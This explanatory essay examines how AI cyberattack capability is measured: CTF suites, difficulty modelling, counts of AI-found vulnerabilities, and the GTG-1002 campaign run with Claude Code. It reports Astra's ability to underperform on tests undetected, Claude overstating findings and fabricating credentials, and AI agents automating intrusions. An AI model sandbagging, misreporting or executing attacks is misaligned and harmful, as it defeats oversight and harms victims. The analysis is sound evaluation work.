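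There is some evidence that the skills behind the CTF scores carry over to more realistic settings. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* tested several models on a copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. One model found a five-step route to other users' data using less than £150 worth of tokens. A basic commercial alarm system missed all of the automated agents' activity, and a more advanced one caught part of it. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, so the test did not measure whether they could break in from outside.

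Testers can also measure attacks on defended networks directly. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen did this. The firm scored the models using network records and intrusion sensors instead of the models' own reports, and only Claude Mythos got all the way through.

### Weighting tasks by difficulty

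Experts could assign more points to harder tasks, but FrontierCyber shows that their predictions of difficulty can be wrong. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty from the results instead. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty b:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and at two units it is 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the passes and failures at once. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that measuring a task's difficulty requires accounting for how capable the models that failed were, so the task's failure rate, though simpler, is not enough.

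Measuring task difficulty and model ability on the same scale makes it possible to compare models that attempted different tasks. Suppose Model C solves 73% of a set of tasks with difficulty −1, and Model D solves 50% of a set with difficulty 1. Model C has the higher score but the lower ability, 0 compared with Model D's 1. Model D should solve about 88% of the easier tasks that Model C attempted.

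The Rasch model also puts tasks and AI systems on the same scale. *CWE-bench* (2026) did this for 250 security tasks, with every agent attempting each task four times. Sixty-six tasks had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent should fail each of them more often than it succeeds. This is more useful than an average for someone worried about the hardest attacks.

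But the Rasch model would still put Model A above Model B in the first example. When all models attempt the same tasks equally often, its ability estimates always follow the total score, as they did in *CWE-bench*. More elaborate versions give extra weight to tasks that better separate strong models from weak ones, but a single ability score still can't describe two models when one is better at short work and the other at long work. It is clearer to report two scores: 100% on short tasks and 0% on long ones for Model A, and 62.5% and 50% for Model B.

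Item response models do not correct bad grading either. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that estimated difficulty can also reflect overly strict tests or impossible tasks. If every model fails a task because its tests are broken, the task looks extremely hard, and weighting by difficulty would give it one of the largest weights in the suite. Standard item response models also assume that tasks are independent once ability and difficulty are taken into account, so families of similar tasks remain a problem.

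### When models have nearly completed a suite

The Rasch formula also explains why a test stops being informative when models do too well on it. One more unit of ability raises a 50% success rate by 23 percentage points but a 99% success rate by only about 0.6 points, a gain that a single broken task could hide.

On Irregular's simpler network attack challenges, Sol averaged 94%, so Astra could gain at most six points. On FrontierCyber, where there was plenty of room to improve, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. OpenAI has retired its internal CTF suite because models were scoring too close to the maximum. Less than a year earlier, the same kind of test had supplied its headline figures.

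AISI's main suite has almost reached this point too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports near-100% success on the suite's longest tasks for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit that low partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to estimate how long a task a model can complete.

The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. Even if the six tasks are independent, a model that could solve only 61% of similar tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on so few tasks therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about how the model would do on others and how far beyond eight hours its ability extends.

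### What failing and passing can support

Failing easy tasks can be stronger evidence than passing them. If an attack on a defended network requires the basic skills that a CTF suite tests, a model that lacks them can't carry out the attack, but having them may not be enough. OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 system card that excelling on all three of its cyber tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for its High threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same phrase about strong performance on a set of 50 CTF challenges.

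Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass an easy test suite 95% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous rises only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48), or 28%. If it fails, the probability falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.32), or 3%.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to biology. In one test, Astra had to predict how mutations would change the function of a well-studied protein, given about half of the laboratory measurements. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the model's most dangerous biological abilities are limited. Astra scored 0.40, below the provisional threshold of 0.60.

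A model's failure on easy tasks is evidence that it can't do dangerous work only under three conditions. The model must have been trying, which is hard to guarantee when Astra can deliberately underperform without monitors noticing. The tasks must also work properly, but in OpenAI's first audit, most of the problems that its model often failed were flawed. Finally, the easy tasks must be prerequisites for the dangerous work. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard, so a model might fail a beginner's exercise and still be capable of a serious attack.

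Failing hard tasks is much weaker evidence of safety, especially when there are few of them. A model that could solve 35% of tasks like the Elite challenges would still have about a 5% chance of failing all seven, as Astra did. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. But Astra had a working attack after 29 hours in the hardened-browser test that OpenAI's experts supervised, where it had web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

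## Counts of software vulnerabilities found by AI

Staged tasks leave some doubt about whether a model's skill carries over to real software. A count of vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker misuse a program) seems to remove that doubt, because nobody planted the flaws and people depend on the software. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Glasswing is the company's programme for securing important software before attackers have a similar model. Its roughly 50 partner organisations had also found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software.

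### From a model's report to a real attack

A flaw passes through several stages before it can hurt anyone. The model reports a suspected flaw, and a person tries to reproduce it and decides whether it is real. Somebody then tells the software's maintainers, who write a patch. The flaw may also get a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An attack also requires a working exploit and someone who uses it on a real target. Once there is evidence of such an attack, the flaw becomes a known exploited vulnerability (KEV). The order varies, and attackers sometimes use a flaw before it has a patch or a CVE.

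Garrity (2026) tracked Glasswing's findings through these stages for the security company VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. By July, the 23,019 findings had led to 1,611 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, 126 CVEs and one confirmed case of exploitation. The table compares these figures with the November totals on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The mid-2026 figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that recorded them when the dashboard opened in May.

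| Stage | Mid-2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a possible flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewers confirm that it is real | 1,587 of 1,752 reviewed (only flaws the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed |
| Maintainers receive a report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| The ledger has an entry | 1,611 | 7,349 |
| The flaw has a CVE | 126 | 230 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 97 | 629 |
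| Someone has a working exploit | no count | no count |
| Attackers use it | 1 | no count |

Only one attack came from 23,019 findings, but most of the drop after the first row reflects candidates still waiting for review. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates and had rejected about 6% of those. Between May and November, the number of candidates rose by 65% while the number of patches rose more than sixfold, so a ratio calculated in the summer was bound to change.

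Patches take time because people have to write them. According to Anthropic, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details, and in May many of the flaws were still within that period. Organisations that fix their own code can patch it faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The number of open-source patches is therefore small partly because volunteers have limited time.

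The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures they could not check. The ledger partly addresses this objection. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the full description of a finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed. A matching hash does not show that the description is correct.

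### How many findings are real and serious

The reviewing firms' 94.2% approval rate is based on a lenient definition of "real", which includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker can't normally reach the affected code. The rate also excludes most of the reports that maintainers had received by November. Anthropic sent 3,225 of those 5,087 reports directly, without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked it to.

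Duplicates can also inflate the counts. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of others. A single finding can also have more than one identifier. At least four findings on the November list have two CVE numbers each, and a finding can have a separate advisory on GitHub, where much open-source software is kept.

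In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. The ledger had 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones, which Garrity took as a reason to doubt the approval rate. The withdrawals are weak evidence, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits the description and the finding gets a new hash. Garrity's other objections are harder to dismiss. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger. Of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

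Severity ratings also fall when people check them. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know which parts of it an attacker can reach. As of May, the reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62.4% of them. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 flaws the model had rated high or critical and projected nearly 3,900 serious ones. The projection assumes that the rate will be the same for the 4,450 flaws still waiting for review.

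After these deductions, Mythos Preview and its sister models had still found thousands of real flaws in software that many people had already examined. That is strong evidence that they can find flaws, but finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. Anthropic's glossary defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis", and a flaw that causes a crash may not let an attacker do anything more than crash the software.

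Counts of exploit code are a poor substitute for the missing row in the table. In 2025, AI-written exploit code that did not work inflated the number of public exploits. A language model can write a plausible script from a public description of almost any flaw, and uploading that script raises the count even if nobody has tested it on a vulnerable machine. A single tested exploit is better evidence of dangerous capability, such as the one Mythos Preview built for wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. That exploit would let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a bank's website.

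### Fourteen exploited flaws out of 1,061

One exploited flaw is too few to give a reliable rate, so Garrity also looked at a larger group of 1,061 CVEs, which combined those credited to Anthropic with a list of AI-assisted discoveries from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Garrity concluded that flaws found by AI are not inherently more likely to be exploited, and that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

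VulnCheck sells information that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits from the idea that only a few of them matter. Anthropic has the opposite incentive because it sells a tool that finds vulnerabilities. The counts are still useful, but comparing the two percentages requires some care.

The 1.3% is the share of a particular group of flaws that attackers have exploited so far. The 1.4% is the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited during the half-year (495) divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period (about 35,000). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495, or 30%, had been public for more than a year.

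A closer comparison would be with the share of new CVEs that attackers used soon after publication. About 200, or roughly 0.6% of the half-year's total, reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days. By that standard, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as others. But this comparison is biased toward a higher rate for AI-found flaws, because some had been public for months, giving attackers more time to use them. With only 14 cases, the AI-found share also has a 95% range of about 0.7% to 2.2% from chance alone. The data don't show whether AI-found flaws are somewhat more or less attractive to attackers than the rest.

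The Glasswing figure is even less informative. At a rate of 1.4%, attackers would have used about 1.8 of the 126 flaws with CVEs, and they actually used 1. That flaw, in the website publishing system Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck saw attackers use it against its canaries, vulnerable machines the company puts online to see who attacks them.

### What a low exploited share leaves open

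These percentages describe what attackers did with flaws that defenders had found and published, so they are a poor guide to what the same model could do for an attacker. If every user had installed the patches before the details came out, the exploited share would probably have been close to zero, however capable Mythos Preview was.

When Glasswing reported its results in May, Anthropic had not released the model to the public, citing the risk of misuse. Most of the findings were still secret, so an attacker would have had to discover them independently. Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what models can do.

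Exploitation lags further behind. For flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, the median time from CVE publication to evidence of an attack was 80 days. Garrity wrote the report in July, so a flaw published in June would often have had no recorded attack yet, even if attackers were going to use it. The data also end before the autumn of 2026, when attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply.

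Flaws that attackers find with AI hardly appear in these counts, because criminals have no reason to apply for a CVE. If investigators later discover such a flaw while examining a break-in, they may be unable to tell that AI was involved, although Google has identified one attacker's zero-day exploit that it believes AI produced.

Publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look, so if the extra flaws were all easy to turn into attacks, early exploitation should have grown along with disclosures. The number of CVEs published rose steeply, but the number that attackers used within 31 days barely changed, from 196 in the first half of 2024 to 194 in the first half of 2025 and about 200 in the first half of 2026. Either many of the new flaws are of little use to attackers, or attackers already had more flaws than they had time to use. Either way, a model that finds more flaws adds less harm,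 at least in the short run, than one would expect from the count.

### A smaller share but more attacks

The percentage of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall while the number they exploit rises. According to Garrity, exploitation of vulnerabilities grew by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of CVEs grew by 45%. The ratio of exploited vulnerabilities to CVEs therefore fell by about a quarter (1.10/1.45 is 0.76), even though defenders had more exploited flaws to deal with.

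Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026, two months more than VulnCheck's report. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the main figures. The number of CVEs published each month more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the year's new vulnerabilities. But that was 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. For flaws that Google rates High Risk, the number went from 28 in twelve months to 75 in eight, a fourfold rise in the monthly rate.

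Counts of exploited flaws are closer to a measure of harm than counts of discovered flaws, but they also depend on who is watching and what they record. VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws in six months, a monthly rate several times Google's, partly because it includes older CVEs. A third of the 495 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, especially in WordPress plugins. Garrity notes that a jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 coincided with a change in record-keeping, when several companies began assigning CVEs to WordPress plugins in large numbers. Of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its own canaries in early 2026, only 12 were on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

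Google's researchers suspect that AI also contributed to the rise by helping attackers exploit "n-days", flaws that were already public when attackers used them. N-days accounted for most of the growth. The researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what a patch fixed, and write an exploit before everyone has installed the patch. A model that did this would find no new vulnerabilities, so this dangerous ability would add nothing to a count of flaws found. A large increase in patches would also give such a model more to analyze.

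The flaws found by AI programmes do seem more serious than average. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws Low Risk and 58% Medium Risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the others. About 3% of each group was rated higher than Medium Risk, so the AI-found flaws were no more likely to be among the most serious.

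Even this difference may come from how people choose targets. Google's researchers attribute it largely to research programmes pointing their AI agents at critical infrastructure and at code that controls privileged access. They also warn that public data understate AI's contribution, because CVE records have no standard label for it and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

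Counts of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from well-known software makers rose faster than the overall count. Epoch AI tracked CVEs from 21 large organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, to exclude unreliable submissions. In June 2026 these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities as in their highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI thinks that better tools almost certainly explain some of the increase, but that more people may also have been looking for vulnerabilities.

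### What bug counts miss

Software testers have long faced that last difficulty. The number of bugs found depends on how many there are, how hard someone looked and how good they were at looking. Suppose every software project has 50 flaws. Model A scans 1,000 projects and spots 10% of their flaws, or 5,000 in total. Model B scans 100 projects and spots 40%, or 2,000 in total. Model A has the higher count, although Model B is four times as likely to spot any given flaw in a project it scans.

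Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is better evidence of progress than the Glasswing total because Mozilla used the two models on versions of the same software, although it may also have searched harder the second time.

Some companies paid human testers bonuses based on how many bugs they reported. Kaner and Bond point out that if this count measured skill on an even scale, a tester with 1,000 bugs would be as far ahead of a colleague with 950 as a tester with 51 is ahead of one with a single bug, and few managers would accept that. They also note that a manager can make a tester look brilliant by assigning a part of the program that is full of bugs. AI searches can benefit in the same way. More than a third of the Glasswing CVEs that were public in November were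 in three projects, wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice.

Rewarding testers for the number of bugs they report gives them a reason to run quick, shallow tests and to report several variants of one fault. Kaner and Bond warn that programmers may then dismiss genuine reports as padding, and they prefer to judge a tester partly by how many bugs get fixed. Anthropic similarly says on its own dashboard that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, though a slow one.

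Flaws also differ greatly in importance. The certificate forgery flaw in wolfSSL and a low-rated wolfSSL flaw that lets data overflow by two bytes each add one to the total. Kaner and Bond mention that some companies give serious bugs more weight, but the gap between Claude's ratings and maintainers' ratings suggests that it would be hard to agree on the weights.

A large count may even be a sign of safety. In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (2000), Fenton and Ohlsson studied two releases of a commercial system with hundreds of modules. According to Fenton and Neil, almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no faults in operation. The likely explanation is that testers had examined those modules thoroughly and removed the faults, while modules with few reported faults had been tested less. Fenton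 and Neil could not confirm this because they had no data on testing effort.

Later research did not confirm the pattern. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the study on five releases of a telecommunications system. In its data and in an earlier replication, the modules with the most faults before release also tended to have the most afterwards. A high bug count can therefore mean either that a program is bad or that someone has cleaned it up, and readers can't tell which from the count alone. wolfSSL's long list of CVEs does not mean it is more dangerous than a library nobody has scanned.

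Fenton and Neil relate the original finding to a 1984 finding by Adams, a researcher at IBM, that a small proportion of the faults in a program cause most of its failures in use. In the failure history of nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from removing a few frequent ones, and that fixes could introduce new errors.

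Security flaws are probably just as unequal, but the important ones are not necessarily those that cause the most ordinary failures. IBM's customers ran into faults by accident, whereas an attacker who knows about a flaw can trigger it on purpose, even if a normal user would meet it once in a thousand years. A flaw's importance depends more on whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, how much control it gives, and how many machines have it. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that met these conditions. In a month like August, which had 10,740 new CVEs, a single flaw is only about 0.01% of the total. Yet Markovic reports that one group of attackers was using the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of publication and five more within a week. They gave themselves higher privileges, stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners on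 the victims' machines.

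## Counts of activity in reports of AI-run cyberattacks

Reports of real attacks are more direct evidence of danger than lists of vulnerabilities that attackers might never use. But the AI developers who write many of these reports mostly see activity rather than damage, so the reports also rely on counts.

The best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The report's most quoted finding is that AI carried out 80–90% of the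 "tactical operations" independently.

### Where the 80–90% came from

Anthropic inferred the percentage from the campaign's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person. Anthropic also noted that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and saw this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for someone to read.

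The request rate is good evidence that people were not directing each step, much as VoidLink's 88,000 lines were good evidence that its developer had not typed them. But we can't use it to distinguish 80% from 60% or 95%, because a single human decision can trigger any number of requests. The imbalance between input and output is weaker evidence, because agents read far more than they write even in ordinary work.

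It is also unclear what the 80–90% is a share of. The full report applies the figure to tactical work and estimates the human part at 10–20% of "total effort". Anthropic's shorter post of the same title attributes 80–90% of "the campaign" to AI. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, Anthropic's Logan Graham described the figure to Congress as a share of the human tasks needed for an effective attack.

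These are different denominators, and the choice makes a large difference. The full report gives typical times for two parts of the operation.

| Part of the operation | Claude's work | Human operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At the midpoints of these ranges, Claude accounts for about 95% of the time in both cases. But people made all of the critical decisions, of which the shorter post reports perhaps four to six per campaign.

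The shorter post originally put the peak at "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this on 14 November 2025, a day after publication, to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". An hour of activity would total 10.8 million requests at 3,000 per second, but only 10,800 at three per second. SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a commentary written within a day of the announcement, repeated the original rate and reasoned that the operation must have been expensive, which raised questions about its funding. That argument is much weaker at the corrected rate. Although the original rate was wrong by a factor of perhaps a thousand, Anthropic did not have to change its account of what the attackers achieved.

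### Who took the decisive steps

People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and decided which data to take. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis from Anthropic, adds that a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine.

Suppose an intrusion takes 1,000 actions, of which 995 are Claude's and five are a human operator's approvals. AI's share of the actions is 99.5%, but the attackers steal nothing if the operator withholds any of the five approvals. The operator, in turn, would have nothing to approve without Claude's work. Because the theft depends on both, AI's share of the actions doesn't measure its share of responsibility for the theft.

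Analysts can better judge the AI's contribution by estimating what the same group could have done without it, and its autonomy by estimating what the AI could have done without human review of its recommendations. Anthropic says that operators reviewed and approved Claude's proposals, but does not say how often they rejected them. If operators accepted nearly every proposal, they could have automated the approvals and lost little, but if they often caught serious mistakes, the campaign might have failed without them.

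Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. A count of credentials or secrets based on Claude's own records would therefore be too high. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the attackers had to check every result.

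SC Media saw a tension between all this checking and the claim of 80–90% autonomy. This may be partly because Claude could do some of the checking itself. It tested exploits with callbacks, in which the attacked server contacts a machine the attackers control, showing that the exploit ran. Judging whether a stolen document is really secret is harder to automate.

Guru and colleagues also found that the number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use, and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 received the maximum score but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more. The correlation between the number of techniques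 and the risk score was 0.27, so the technique count explains only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

The kind of technique was more informative. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's high risk to how it chained techniques together, with an AI agent making many of the choices.

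The score does not measure damage, though. Anthropic designed it, Claude grades part of it, and it gives extra points for access through tools that can automate an attack. GTG-1002's perfect score therefore partly reflects Anthropic's view that automation is dangerous.

### The critics and their answer

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account, mainly because they could not check it. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that good incident reports include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. BleepingComputer reports in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information. The Stack pointed out that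 Anthropic's report did not name any of the open-source tools the attackers used.

Nearly seven months after the announcement, Guru and colleagues reported that the group had stolen keys and other credentials from a victim's cloud systems and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal. These details still come from Anthropic. MITRE has also added the campaign to its catalogue, but every technique in the entry cites the same single reference, so it is not independent confirmation.

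The critics' other main argument was that the campaign had not worked very well. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked how much the autonomy mattered when so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have worked better. The attackers relied on network scanners, password crackers and similar tools that had existed for years and defenders could already detect. Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, an old hacking toolkit that was useful but did not make attackers much more capable.

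SC Media estimated the success rate at 10–17%, or three to five of the 30 targets. It suggested that either the defences had worked or the AI-driven approach had serious limitations. The numbers are too small to decide between these explanations. If four attacks succeeded, the 95% range for the success rate is about 4% to 31%. Nobody outside the group knows how often it breaks into similar targets without AI. A success rate of 13% would be poor against neglected home computers but might be very good against large technology companies and government agencies.

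Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports an opposing view from Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University. He called the attacks themselves "trivial" but was alarmed that AI had largely orchestrated them. On this view, breaching even a few major targets is significant if it takes very little human labour.

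Anthropic's figures suggest that the attacks took little of the operators' time. If each campaign required four to six decisions and each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, an operator spent between eight minutes and two hours on each target. For 30 targets, that is 4 to 60 hours, or 1 to 15 hours for each of the four breaches. This rough estimate leaves out the work of building the system, choosing the targets and checking many of Claude's results, and it assumes that every attack reached the later stages.

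Live Science concluded that most experts did not think the significance depended on whether Claude had done 50% or 90% of the work. But the difference could matter a lot if the percentage represents human labour saved. If AI does a share s of the labour for each target, the same staff can attack 1/(1 − s) times as many targets. That is twice as many at 50%, five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%. The harm may not increase in proportion to the number of attacks.

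### When quantity is the danger

The number of attacks matters because a victim can lose just as much to a routine attack as to a brilliant one. An AI system with no unusual skill could therefore do great harm by attacking often enough. This is a serious objection to dismissing counts of activity, and a simple formula captures it:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose one attacker makes 30 attempts with a 13% success rate, and another makes 3,000 attempts with a 1% success rate. The first can expect about 4 breaches and the second, despite its lower success rate, can expect 30. Similarly, the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited has fallen while the number exploited has grown.

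Differences in loss per victim can reverse the ranking. If the first attacker's 4 victims are large companies that lose $20 million each, the total is $80 million. If the second attacker's 30 victims are small firms that lose $200,000 each, the total is $6 million.

A large number of attempts can also change the other two factors. One reason is detection. Suppose each attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign. An attacker who plans n attempts can then expect to make

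(1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

of them. With d = 1%, the attacker who planned 3,000 attempts will make only about 100 on average, and can expect one success. The attacker who planned 30 will make about 26 and can expect 3.4 successes. The smaller campaign now does more harm, if the loss per success is the same. GTG-1002 ran into this problem itself, as Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

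A shortage of targets also limits what volume can achieve. If an attacker cares about only ten organisations, 3,000 attempts mean 300 on each. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the probability of breaching a given organisation at least once is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The attacker would probably breach nine or ten organisations, rather than 30 (1% of 3,000), and most further attempts would add nothing. Even with thousands of possible targets, a sensible attacker starts with the most valuable ones, so the average loss per breach falls as the campaign grows.

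The table gives the expected number of organisations breached in each case.

| Assumption | 30 attempts at 13% | 3,000 attempts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt goes ahead, each on a different target | 3.9 | 30 |
| Each attempt has a 1% chance of ending the campaign | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Only ten targets, attacked equally often | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The expected number of breaches can also mislead when organisations share defences. If 3,000 organisations have separate defences and each has a 1% chance of being breached, the attacker will usually breach about 20 to 40. If they all depend on the same security product, there may be a 1% chance that all 3,000 are breached and a 99% chance that none are. The expected number is 30 in both cases, but only the second includes a real possibility of a catastrophe. Organisations that share information can also lower the attacker's success rate during a campaign,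 because the first victim's report helps the others block the attack.

The objection is therefore partly right. The ability to attack thousands of targets cheaply is dangerous in itself, and OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack explicitly covers removing bottlenecks to scale. But a count of attempts is a poor measure of that ability without some information about how many succeed and how much they harm the victims.

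### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Most involve "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI agent run hacking tools. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and said the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise have lacked.

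The frameworks are now fast, cheap to run at scale and exhaustive in their searches. They can find a key in minutes that might have gone unnoticed for years after someone forgot it. Volume may therefore raise the success rate as well as the number of attempts, because an agent that tries every entry point will find the one left unsecured. Speed can have the same effect. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that attackers now begin scanning for newly announced flaws within minutes, often before defenders have finished reading the advisory.

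The current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks still caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity.

The NCSC gave no figure for its "marked rise", and the timing is a little puzzling. Earlier in November, officials had pointed to a surge in newly found vulnerabilities, but Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Reports of incidents may have taken time to reach the agency. Or attacks may have risen by then, but by much less than the number of vulnerabilities.

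On 5 December, the FBI warned of a shift towards "largely automated" attacks. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, but gives no number of attacks or victims. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a Trump administration executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that another federal agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

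Much of the activity in the FBI's notice, such as probing login pages and guessing passwords, may have failed. The evidence it links to the attackers includes captured replies from servers that refused them access. But the FBI warns that AI-enabled attacks can chain several minor configuration errors together to take control of a system. It advises organisations to fix errors that lie on a path to important systems, rather than just working down a list ranked by severity. A count of minor errors would not show which of them form such a path.

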